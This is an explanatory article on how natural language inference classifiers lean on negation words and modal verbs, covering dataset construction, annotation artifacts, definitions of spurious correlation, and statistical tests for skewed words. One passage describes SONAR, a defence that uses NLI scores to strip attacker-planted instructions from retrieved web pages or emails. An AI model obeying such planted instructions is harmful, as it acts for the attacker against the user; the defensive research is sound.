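# Keyword Shortcuts in Natural Language Inference: How Entailment Classifiers Rely on Negation Words and Modal Verbs

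## Natural language inference and the keyword shortcut

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what the truth of one sentence, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. Older work calls this task recognizing textual entailment. A program that assigns these labels, an NLI classifier, can score well on standard tests by relying on words like "not", "never", "must" and "may" while taking too little account of what the sentences mean. Researchers have documented this reliance much better for negation than for modal verbs.

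Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three hypotheses:

- "There are animals outdoors." This is an entailment, since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This is neutral. The dogs might be puppies and there might be a stick, but the premise doesn't settle either point.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." This is a contradiction, because the dogs can't run and sit at the same time.

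The example comes from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave to the people who wrote the dataset in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The third label depends on the assumption that the pets on the couch are the dogs in the field, which most readers make without noticing. The standard in NLI is what a careful reader would infer, which is looser than logical proof, and *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes common sense as part of the usual understanding of the task. Bowman and colleagues treat a race car driver who leaps from a burning car as a driver escaping danger, although the leap could put the driver in greater danger. Some applications need a stricter rule. The contract guidelines in *Know Your Limits* (2026) allow entailment only where the premise guarantees the hypothesis,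 and they tell annotators to disregard business custom.

Whether two sentences contradict each other often depends on whether they describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" are contradictory if they describe the same sinking, and neutral otherwise. Bowman and colleagues point out that neither assumption works for every pair. If annotators never assume a shared event, contradictions almost disappear from the data. If they always assume one, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. Negation raises the same problem, since "a dog is not running" contradicts "a dog is running" only if both sentences describe the same dog.

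### How people wrote the training pairs

Two English datasets supply most of the training material. The first is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), for which Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, each new caption became a hypothesis, and the type of caption determined the label. Basing all the captions on the same photo solved most of the same-event problem. The corpus contains 570,152 pairs, and the hypotheses average only about eight words.

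For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more annotators chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the official one. That label matched the original writer's in 91% of cases, but all five people agreed on only 58% of the pairs. Agreement was lowest on neutral. The official labels are therefore good but somewhat uncertain, and a classifier that misses one hasn't necessarily misread the sentence.

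In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same protocol to build MultiNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of text, including government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. For non-fiction, annotators had to write one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so researchers can test a classifier on kinds of text it was not trained on.

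Modal verbs became much more common when NLI datasets moved away from captions. A caption describes what is visible in a picture, and pictures don't show obligations or likelihoods. In the development sets (the data researchers hold out to check a model while they build it), Williams and colleagues found modal verbs in under 1% of SNLI pairs and 28% of MultiNLI pairs, and negation in 5% of SNLI pairs and 31% of MultiNLI pairs. A classifier trained on SNLI alone therefore gets very few examples of "must" or "may", so its NLI training has little effect on how it handles them.

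The protocol also affected how workers worded their sentences. A paid worker who has to write a definitely false sentence quickly can add "not" to a true one. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, and the worker's contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called patterns that arise this way annotation artifacts, and found that negation words are associated with contradiction in both datasets. They trace some other artifacts to the two-dogs example itself. "Animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, though neither word is very common, and neutral hypotheses often add a purpose, such as catching the stick. The false sentence in that example contains no negation, however, so the habit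 of adding "not" seems to have come from the workers themselves.

### What training rewards

A neural classifier is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turn a pair of sentences into three probabilities, one per label. In the design of Bowman and colleagues, one part of the network converts each sentence into a list of 100 numbers, and a second part takes the two lists together and computes the probabilities. Current classifiers usually start from a transformer, a type of network that somebody has already trained on a great deal of ordinary text, and process both sentences at once. The training signal is much the same. For each pair the program computes a loss:

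loss = −ln(probability assigned to the correct label)

The loss is zero when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the average loss. Since the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, the classifier can lower it by using any pattern that helps predict the label, whether the pattern reflects what the sentences mean or only how workers tended to write them.

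In an invented example, 100 training hypotheses contain "never", and 60 of them are contradictions, 20 are neutral and 20 are entailments. A classifier that gives every label a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10 on these pairs. If it shifts to 0.6 for contradiction and 0.2 for each of the others, the loss drops to 0.95, and it can make this shift without using the premise at all. Working out how premise and hypothesis relate would lower the loss much further, but that takes a far more complex arrangement of parameters. The pressure to learn it comes mainly from the 40 pairs that are not contradictions, which carry about two thirds of the remaining loss after the shift. The rarer such exceptions are in the training data, the less training does to weaken the shortcut.

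The early SNLI results suggest how well a classifier can do using words alone. Bowman and colleagues tested a model that adds up the numerical representations of the words in each sentence, ignoring their order. It labelled 75.3% of test pairs correctly, only about two points below the 77.6% of an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence. That gap is small given that the first model can't distinguish a man biting a dog from a dog biting a man. Any model needs to use the words, but the errors look like the result of word association. When the premise described a German shepherd biting a man in padded arm protection, all the models labelled "A man bit a dog" as an entailment. They also labelled "A girl can't stand the ocean" as an entailment of a premise about a girl throwing sand toward the ocean, even though the hypothesis contains a negated modal verb, so a keyword doesn't always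 outweigh other cues.

These models are more than a decade old and today's are far stronger, but the training objective still rewards a classifier for picking up a useful pattern. Gururangan and colleagues looked at several language and image tasks and concluded that models trained on labelled examples will use shortcuts if the data contain any.

### Negation and modal verbs

The word "not" can appear in pairs with any of the three labels. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, define polarity as whether a sentence affirms or negates an event description. The premise "John did not visit PlaceA" and the hypothesis "John visited PlaceA" describe the same event with opposite polarity, so the label is contradiction. If the hypothesis is instead "John visited PlaceB", the label is neutral, because the premise is still negative but has no bearing on PlaceB. If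 both sentences deny the same visit, their polarities agree and the label is entailment.

The second idea is scope, the part of a sentence that a negation or modal verb applies to. In "The clinic doesn't open on Sundays but it does take calls", the negation applies to opening but not to taking calls. Scope can be unclear even to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Everybody didn't leave", which can mean that nobody left or that some people stayed. It also notes that English words such as "nobody", "never" and "few" have negation built in, so a search for "not" misses them.

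Modal verbs express how likely, necessary or permitted something is. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) counted "can", "could", "may", "might", "must", "will", "would" and "should"; contracts also use "shall". The same verb can carry different kinds of meaning. The encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* defines epistemic modality as concerning what is possible or necessary given what people know and the evidence they have, as in "Anna's coat is gone, so she must have left." Deontic modality concerns what rules require or allow, as in "Anna must leave by ten." In the first example the speaker concludes that Anna has left, while the second leaves open whether she will.

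Modal verbs also differ in strength. "Must" is stronger than "may", so a reader who accepts that Anna must have left will accept that she may have left, but not the other way round. When a modal is negated, scope matters again. "Visitors must not park here" and "Visitors may not park here" both forbid parking, the first by requiring people not to park and the second by denying them permission. "Visitors need not park here" only lifts a requirement, and "may not" in "It may not rain" expresses a possibility, not a prohibition.

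### The keyword heuristic

A keyword heuristic is a rule that picks the label based on whether certain words are present, regardless of the content they apply to. The simplest one for negation would be to choose contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "not". The two invented pairs below share a hypothesis and illustrate this rule.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Label under the rule |
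|---|---|---|---|
| The museum was open all weekend. | The museum was not open on Saturday. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The museum was closed all weekend. | The museum was not open on Saturday. | Entailment | Contradiction |

Both rows have the same hypothesis, so no rule based on the hypothesis alone can label both correctly. But in a test set written the way SNLI was, pairs like the first row would outnumber pairs like the second, so the keyword shortcut would raise the score. A good result on the standard test is therefore poor evidence that a classifier doesn't use the shortcut. A strong reaction to "not" isn't a problem in itself, because deleting "not" from the first row changes the correct label to entailment, and a sound classifier has to react to that change too.

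A similar rule for modal verbs might be that "may" in the hypothesis means the label is neutral. This rule fails on "The museum lets visitors take photographs" followed by "Visitors may take photographs", which is an entailment. It's less clear that classifiers learn such a rule. Williams and colleagues found that contradiction was the most common label for MultiNLI pairs with negation, but that pairs with a modal verb were split almost evenly among the labels, which would give a classifier less to exploit. However, they counted all modal verbs together, so if "must" and "may" favor different labels, the differences could cancel out.

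### Small classifiers inside larger systems

In 2026 anyone can ask a large language model whether one sentence follows from another. Small NLI classifiers are still used because they cost little to run, are fast, and give the same output each time for the same input. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained on MultiNLI as widely used tools for comparing meanings and as parts of filters. The paper's system, SONAR, protects a language model against instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or email. It uses entailment and contradiction scores to compare each retrieved sentence with the user's request and with neighbouring sentences, then deletes the sentences that don't fit.

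In a system like this, a classifier that gave a high contradiction score to any line containing "not" could delete harmless lines, such as a recipe's warning that the sauce must not boil. Datta and colleagues report that attacks almost never succeeded against SONAR and that the user's task still worked, so a keyword effect, if there is one, was too small to break the system on their data. It might matter more for users whose documents contain many more warnings.

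Other systems use NLI on text where these words are common. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), on retrieving biomedical evidence, argues that SNLI and MultiNLI encourage models to look for words like "no" instead of reasoning. Legal text has its own constructions, such as negation by exception, which Koreeda and Manning (2021) found makes contracts harder for NLI in *ContractNLI*. *Privacy Washing* (2026), which looks for contradictions within privacy policies, uses the NLI label only for screening and has several other models verify what it flags. This limits the damage from false alarms, since each one leads only to an extra check. It helps less with missed contradictions, because those the small classifier doesn't flag may never reach the models that would have caught them.

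## When relying on "not" or "must" is a mistake

Before testing a classifier for keyword shortcuts, a tester has to decide what a correct classifier would do with the keyword. As the museum example showed, it can't simply ignore "not". For simple sentences about one event, Doan and colleagues describe correct behaviour with a short formula:

r = m × p₁ × p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the polarities of the premise and the hypothesis, +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The value of m is 1 if the sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't. The label r is +1 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 0 for neutral. Adding "not" to the hypothesis flips the sign of p₂, which reverses the label if m is 1 and leaves it neutral if m is 0. So "not" alone doesn't determine the label, which also depends on m and p₁.

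The formula only works for very simple sentences. It labels "No one visited PlaceA" followed by "John visited PlaceA" as neutral because the subjects differ, but the correct label is contradiction.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers often call keyword shortcuts spurious correlations, but they disagree about what "spurious" means. In statistics it usually means the correlation isn't causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon, though changing the tide wouldn't make the night brighter. The word "cat", which is associated with contradiction in SNLI, is spurious in this sense because nothing about cats makes a hypothesis false. "Not" is harder to classify because it often does make a hypothesis false.

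Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found that language researchers define spurious correlations in three ways. Some call a correlation spurious if there is no good reason for it, and others if it doesn't hold in new contexts. The strictest definition covers every correlation between a single word and a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that the correlation between "not" and contradiction might count as genuine under the first definition. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) has a middle category, reasonable heuristics, for rules like "a review containing 'good' is positive", which usually work but can fail under negation or sarcasm. Linking "not" with contradiction looks like such a rule.

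The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single word, taken alone, carries any information about the label:

P(label | word) = 1 / (number of labels)

In NLI that probability would be one third for every word. In the invented data of the previous section, 60 of 100 hypotheses with "never" were contradictions, so the probability was 0.6 and the correlation would count as spurious. Gardner and colleagues argue that a sentence's meaning comes from how its words combine. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent speaker knows it can also be used sarcastically and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

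They concede, however, that using "amazing" as a clue helps if the goal is only to sort film reviews accurately. It becomes a problem when the goal is to find out whether a machine understands language. By the same reasoning, a keyword shortcut might do little harm to somebody whose documents closely resemble the training data.

The definition also allows "not" to affect the correct label. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a toy training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no word alone gives any information about the label, and the set meets the condition of Gardner and colleagues. Yet replacing "not" with "very" always reverses the correct label, so "not" is essential in every review that contains it.

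Schwartz and Stanovsky use this set to argue against the strict definition. A model could memorize the four phrases and then get "not very good" wrong, because it has learned that "very good" is positive. If "amazing" is spurious because its context can reverse its effect, then so are "very good" and longer phrases. But balancing the labels for every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, would leave nothing to learn. This is a strong argument against trying to remove every correlation from training data, but a weaker one against balancing single words in a test set, where the aim is only to make an easy shortcut useless.

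### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that the word "spurious" covers two different kinds of feature. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as the director's name in the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", where another name would leave the sentiment unchanged. Others are needed to determine the label. Their NLI example has the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, but nobody could determine that with the word "not" blanked out.

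They express the difference with two probabilities borrowed from research on causation. In both, the rest of the example, its context, stays fixed.

- **Probability of necessity (PN):** given an example that contains the word and has a certain label, the probability that the label would change if a different word took its place.
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** given an example that lacks the word and has some other label, the probability that putting the word in would produce the label in question.

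We find the PN of "not" for contradiction in the differential example by replacing "not" with other words that fit. "The differential will also grow" and "The differential will eventually grow" don't contradict the premise, but "The differential will never grow" still does. If there were ten equally likely replacements and only "never" preserved the contradiction, PN would be 0.9.

To find PS, we start with "The differential will also grow", which the premise supports, and replace "also" with "not". This produces a contradiction, so PS is 1 in this context and "not" is sufficient here as well. If the premise were instead "The bank publishes the differential every month", the label would be neutral with either word, so PS would be 0. Joshi and colleagues average both probabilities over many contexts. When they call negation words necessary but not sufficient, they mean that the average PN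 is high and the average PS is low.

Even PN varies from one example to another. In one of their counterexamples, the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis has the woman angrily remarking, "This will not work!" The contradiction comes from "angrily" and would survive without "not". To estimate the average PN, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and labelled the results themselves. The average was 0.8 for negation words and 0 for exclamation marks they had planted in the data. The 0.8 is rough with so few examples, but the contrast with 0 is clear. They give no comparable estimate of PS and instead rely on reasoning about examples.

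Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, so "not" counts as spurious for them too. They concede that context can change the effect of almost any word, which would make nearly every word at least slightly spurious. They disagree with Gardner and colleagues mainly about how a model should behave. Joshi and colleagues take the competency view to rule out any reliance on a single word, and object that even a perfect reader has to rely on "not". Judging by the toy reviews, the two positions are closer than this objection implies. A dataset can satisfy the competency condition while the correct answers still depend on "not", and both sides would fault a classifier that predicted contradiction whenever the word appeared.

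In real training data, "not" probably correlates with contradiction both because of its meaning and because workers habitually add it. Counting how often "not" appears with contradiction can't separate these two causes.

### When the prediction should stay the same

A common way to look for shortcuts is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the prediction changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this idea a formal definition. Let X(z) be the text as it would be if some property Z had the value z and all else were the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

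f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. In one of their examples, a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" changes the prediction. A tester can reasonably object to that, and could run the same test with a director's name.

A classifier should not be required to keep the same label when a negation word is replaced. If its label never changed when "not" was replaced with "also", it would give "The differential will not grow" and "The differential will also grow" the same label. The correct labels differ, so at least one of its answers would be wrong.

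Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which associations are spurious. For negation in MultiNLI, they used a weaker condition than training the classifier to ignore negation. Among pairs with the same correct label, the predictions should be distributed the same way whether or not the hypothesis contains a negation word. A perfect classifier meets this condition because its predictions depend only on the correct label, but it would fail a test of invariance to "not".

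Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar of restaurant reviews to show that whether a word predicts the label doesn't determine whether changing the word would change the label, or vice versa. Suppose reviewers mostly like pizza and dislike sushi. "Pizza" then predicts a positive review, although replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change a sentence's sentiment. Now suppose that positive reviewers write "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing" equally often, and negative reviewers write "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious" equally often. "Isn't" then doesn't help predict the sentiment, but changing it to "is" always reverses the sentiment.

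Such a perfect balance is unlikely in practice. In another invented case, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, 10% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones use "isn't". Three quarters of the reviews with "isn't" are then negative, even though all the reviewers wrote normally. A correlation between "not" and a label is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the data.

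Eisenstein adds that neither criterion separates "isn't" from "delicious", because changing either word can reverse the sentiment, and somebody could balance the data for either one. A reason to suspect negation in particular has to come from knowledge of the task. NLI provides one because the label describes a relation between two sentences, and a word in the hypothesis shouldn't determine that relation without the premise.

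*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated system for finding shortcuts in text classifiers and calls negation "logically independent" of the inference relation. This is right in the sense that "not" can appear with any label, but deleting "not" from a particular pair may well change that pair's label. When the system edits a keyword out of a pair, a second language model therefore checks that the relation between the sentences is still the same. There would be little need for this check if negation had no bearing on the label. In a sample of 100 accepted edits, the original label was still correct in 94.

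### Overreacting to a keyword and ignoring it

A classifier can make two opposite mistakes with "not". It can choose a label because the word is present, even when the content supports a different one, or it can ignore the word when it matters. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) describes such errors more generally, calling a classifier fickle if its prediction changes when the correct label doesn't, and obstinate if its prediction stays the same when the correct label changes.

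These terms describe how a classifier responds to a particular edit, so they don't correspond exactly to the two faults. A classifier that ignores "not" is obstinate when somebody adds or deletes the word. One that overreacts to "not" may be fickle when somebody rewrites "closed" as "not open", and obstinate when somebody keeps "not" and changes the sentence around it.

Researchers have found clear evidence of classifiers ignoring negation. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs like "The cowboy fell off a horse at the competition" and "The cowboy fell off a racehorse at the competition". The label is neutral because the horse might not have been a racehorse. With "did not fall" in both sentences, the label becomes entailment, because someone who didn't fall off any horse can't have fallen off a racehorse. The label stays neutral when the negation applies to something else,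 as in "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse".

DeBERTa, a transformer classifier trained on MultiNLI and two other datasets, was right on 82% to 91% of items in the four conditions where ignoring negation gives the correct answer, but on only 5% in the two conditions where exactly one negation affected the label. Random guessing would score far higher, so the errors were systematic, and the classifier almost always answered as though the negation weren't there.

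The same classifier could still overreact to negation in other pairs. In the ScoNe items, the premise and hypothesis share the negation, whereas in a typical SNLI contradiction only the hypothesis has one. A classifier might react strongly to a "not" that appears in only one sentence and ignore one that appears in both.

Making a classifier less sensitive to harmless changes of wording can make it miss changes that alter the correct label. Chen and colleagues trained two classifiers on MultiNLI while randomly swapping in synonyms, so that small changes of wording would stop affecting the predictions. For BERT, an older transformer, the share of successful synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the share of cases in which an antonym changed the correct label but not the prediction rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a related model, it rose from 56% to 67%. They didn't test negation words,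 but a classifier trained to keep the same prediction when "not" is added or removed would plausibly learn to ignore the word.

### The same two faults with modal verbs

Both faults can also occur with modal verbs. In the annotation guidelines of *Know Your Limits*, "must" and "shall" express obligation, "may" expresses permission, and "shall not" and "may not" express prohibition. The invented examples below follow those guidelines.

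Suppose a classifier has learned to answer neutral whenever the hypothesis contains "must". Given the premise "The supplier has a duty to insure the goods" and the hypothesis "The supplier must insure the goods", it overreacts to "must" and answers neutral, although the correct label is entailment. A classifier that ignores modal verbs would get that pair right but fail if the premise were "The supplier may insure the goods". It would treat the two sentences as identical and answer entailment. The correct label is neutral, since permission to do something doesn't settle whether there is a duty to do it. In a contract review, this mistake would cause an option to be reported as an obligation.

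Because "must" is stronger than "may", a classifier that ignores modal verbs is right by luck when the premise has "must" and the hypothesis has "may". Its fault shows only when the premise has "may" and the hypothesis has "must".

Necessity is also harder to determine for modal verbs than for "not". In the example of the supplier with a duty to insure the goods, changing "must" to "shall" or "may" in the hypothesis preserves the entailment under the contract guidelines. Changing it to "will" makes the label neutral, because people don't always do their duty. PN therefore depends heavily on which replacements are likely. Joshi and colleagues estimated PN for negation, word overlap and punctuation but not for any modal verb, so applying their scheme to "must" and "may" is based on reasoning rather than measurements.

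### Which edit to test

Joshi and colleagues argue that when a feature is necessary, the test should be whether a classifier treats it as sufficient. For a keyword such as "not", the tester should keep the word and change the other content so that the correct label changes. Deleting "not" and counting every changed prediction as an error is a poor test, because the deletion can change the correct label. It would penalize a classifier that correctly changes its prediction and reward one that ignores negation.

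| Edit | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The library closed at six. | The library was not open at seven. | Entailment |
| Keep "not", change the content | The library closed at eight. | The library was not open at seven. | Contradiction |
| Delete "not" | The library closed at six. | The library was open at seven. | Contradiction |
| Reword without "not" | The library closed at six. | The library was shut at seven. | Entailment |

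A classifier that predicts contradiction in both of the first two rows may be relying on "not". Deleting "not" can still test for the opposite fault, as long as the tester expects the label to change. If the prediction stays at entailment, the classifier may be ignoring the word. A tester who wants an unchanged prediction has to reword the sentence without changing its meaning, as in the last row. For "must" in a contract, the equivalent would be replacing it with "shall".

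Joshi and colleagues point out that changing the content brings in new words, and the classifier may get the example wrong because of those words rather than the keyword. Ravuru and Srivastava start with a check that requires no editing. They collect existing examples that contain the keyword but don't have the label usually associated with it, and measure how often the classifier predicts that label anyway. For "not", those would be the entailment and neutral pairs with a negated hypothesis, where a classifier that relies on the word should predict contradiction too often.

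## Finding words in the training data that predict the label

SNLI and MultiNLI are public, so a tester can search them for keyword shortcuts before writing a single test sentence, even if somebody else trained the classifier. The work has four steps:

1. Count how often each word occurs in hypotheses with each label.
2. Find the words whose counts are more lopsided than chance would explain.
3. Train a separate classifier on the hypotheses alone and see how many labels it gets right.
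4. Check whether the original classifier reacts to the lopsided words.

The earlier steps show what the classifier could have learned from the data. To find out what it actually learned, a tester needs the last step, which is the only one that examines the classifier itself.

### Counting words by label

The simplest measure is the conditional probability of a label given a word. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, calculate it directly from counts:

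P(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

For "never" in the earlier invented data, this was 0.6 for contradiction. Leaving the premises out of the count makes sense because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise, so any word in a premise occurs about equally often with all three labels.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that probability divided by the label's overall share of the data:

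PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ] = log [ P(label | word) / P(label) ]

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero if they are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. For "never" in the invented data, with three equally common labels, it is ln(0.6 / 0.333) = 0.59. The highest possible value is ln 3 = 1.10, when a word occurs with only one label.

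PMI is unreliable for rare words, because a word that occurs only in contradictions gets the maximum of 1.10 whether it occurs three times or a thousand. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The word with three occurrences then has counts of 103, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its PMI falls to 0.02. Smoothing lowers the PMI of a frequent phrase much less. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) found "nobody is" 1,784 times in the SNLI training data, always in contradictions, and its PMI would still be about 1.0 after smoothing.

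The order of the resulting list depends a lot on how heavily frequency is weighted. Román Jaimes compared two ways of ranking two-word phrases for contradiction. Multiplying the log ratio by the number of times the phrase occurs with the label ranks "in the" first, because it occurs 33,127 times, although only 42% of those are contradictions. Multiplying by the logarithm of that number ranks "nobody is" first and brings "no one", "are no" and "is no" into the top fifteen. He regards "in the" as noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to find phrases that nearly determine the label, but a small skew in a very common phrase can still affect many predictions.

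Negation words are near the top of most of these lists. Gururangan and colleagues name "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as strong indicators of contradiction, and found "no" in 7.6% of MultiNLI contradictions and "never" in 5.0%. Poliak and colleagues call words that strongly predict a label give-away words. Among the ten most frequent give-away words for contradiction in SNLI, "Nobody" occurred only in contradictions, and 84% of the occurrences of "no" were in contradictions. Three others were about sleeping. SNLI's captions describe photos that mostly show people doing things, so a quick way to contradict a caption is to write that the person is asleep.

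These words cover less of the data than their scores might suggest. "No" and "never" together occur in at most 12.6% of MultiNLI contradictions, assuming no hypothesis contains both, and those contradictions make up roughly 4% of all pairs. A classifier could depend on the two words completely and most of its predictions would be unaffected. The share of affected predictions would be much larger for users whose documents are full of negation.

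### Telling a real skew from chance

If a word appears in 30 examples and 15 of them are labeled contradiction, the high share of contradictions could easily be due to chance. Gardner and colleagues built a statistical test for this, based on a simple model of how bias gets into a dataset.

Suppose there are only two labels, and that in an unbiased world a certain word would occur equally often with each. A worker thinks of an example containing the word. If it has the label that the worker associates with the word, it goes into the dataset. If it has the other label, the worker rejects it with probability r and thinks of a new example. Out of 200 ideas containing the word, all 100 with the expected label survive, along with 100(1 − r) of the others. The share with the expected label is therefore

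P(label | word) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With no rejection, this is 0.5. If workers reject half of the unexpected examples, it is 0.67, and if they reject all of them, it is 1. For three labels, with the same rejection rate r for both unexpected ones, it is 1 / (3 − 2r). Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough description of what biased writing produces, not as a claim about how people write sentences.

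The model also explains why a bigger dataset doesn't help. In a dataset with n occurrences of the word, the observed share varies around p = 1 / (2 − r), with variance

p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² × n)

If r is 0.5, the standard deviation of the observed share is about 0.047 with 100 occurrences and 0.0047 with 10,000. More data from the same workers brings the share closer to 0.67, not to 0.5.

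To test a word, Gardner and colleagues start by assuming there is no bias and calculate how surprising the observed share p̂ would be:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third for SNLI. They tested a vocabulary of 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01. Without an adjustment, about 280 unbiased words would fail by luck, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each word then has to reach a level of 0.01 / 28,000, or about 0.00000036, which corresponds to a z of about 4.96. Solving for the share gives

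threshold = 1/3 + 4.96 × √(2/9) / √n ≈ 0.333 + 2.34 / √n

| Occurrences of the word (n) | Share above which the skew is significant |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 |
| 900 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 |
| 90,000 | 0.34 |

In the invented example, "never" just passes the threshold, at 0.6 with 100 occurrences. Strictly, each word should count as three tests, one per label, but this barely changes the result, and the threshold at 900 occurrences stays at about 0.41.

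This test and PMI disagree most in the bottom rows of the table. A word that occurs 90,000 times and goes with one label 36% of the time is far over the threshold, but its PMI is only 0.08, so it would never appear in a list of the top words by PMI. Gardner and colleagues found many more skewed words in SNLI than a PMI ranking would suggest. The words with the highest z for neutral were "for" and "to", probably because many neutral hypotheses add a purpose. The word with the highest z for entailment was "there".

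A high z means that the skew is unlikely to be chance, but the skew may still be small. When Gardner and colleagues tested a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI, far fewer words were significant, so a small dataset can look clean only because it has too few examples to reveal the skew. The formula also treats every occurrence of a word as independent, but SNLI's workers wrote over 200 hypotheses each on average, so one person's favorite phrase can be counted many times. The test therefore somewhat overstates significance, which matters mainly for words close to the threshold.

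The value of p₀ should be the label's actual share of the data. WANLI (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset built from sentences written by the language model GPT-3, and only 15% of its training pairs are contradictions. If a third of the training pairs containing a word are contradictions, the word would look balanced with p₀ set to one third, but that share is more than twice the 15% expected by chance.

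### Counting modal verbs as well

The best-known word lists for SNLI and MultiNLI don't include "must", "may" or any other modal verb. This is weak evidence for SNLI, because the dataset has hardly any modal verbs. For MultiNLI, the main evidence on whether modal verbs predict the label is still the count by Williams and colleagues. Contradiction made up 48% of the pairs with negation, but no label made up more than 35% of the pairs with a modal verb, which is about the same as the most common label's share of the whole development set.

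However, that count could hide a skew because it groups all modal verbs together and covers both premises and hypotheses. Modal verbs in premises are balanced across the labels by design. MultiNLI premises average 22 words and hypotheses are much shorter, so many of the modal verbs are probably in premises. If half of the counted pairs had a modal verb only in the premise, a word that appeared with the neutral label 40% of the time in hypotheses would appear with it less than 37% of the time in the combined count. The 48% figure for negation is probably too low for the same reason.

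It's worth running the count again for modal verbs, in hypotheses only, with a separate row for each verb. "Must not", "may not" and "need not" should also have their own rows, since otherwise a skew caused by "not" will seem to come from the modal. This takes a few minutes, because the same program that counts "never" can count "may". The program can't distinguish the "may" of permission from the "may" of possibility, so a tester who finds a skew has to read a sample of the sentences to see which sense is causing it.

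### A classifier that never sees the premise

Counting single words misses clues that come from phrases, sentence length or grammar. A hypothesis-only baseline, which is a classifier trained and tested on the hypothesis without the premise, picks up many of these clues. If the label depended on both sentences, this baseline should do little better than always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues tried this in 2018 with fastText, a simple text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. The "matched" test set below covers the genres in MultiNLI's training data, and the "mismatched" set covers the other five.

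| Test set | Always the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The result on SNLI was surprising at the time because the model got two thirds of the answers right when given only one of the two sentences in each pair. Other researchers have since raised the figure only a little, to between 70% and 72%, with larger transformers, while Román Jaimes got 61.6% with a small one. The score depends on the model as well as the data, so a weak baseline can make a dataset seem to contain fewer shortcuts than it does.

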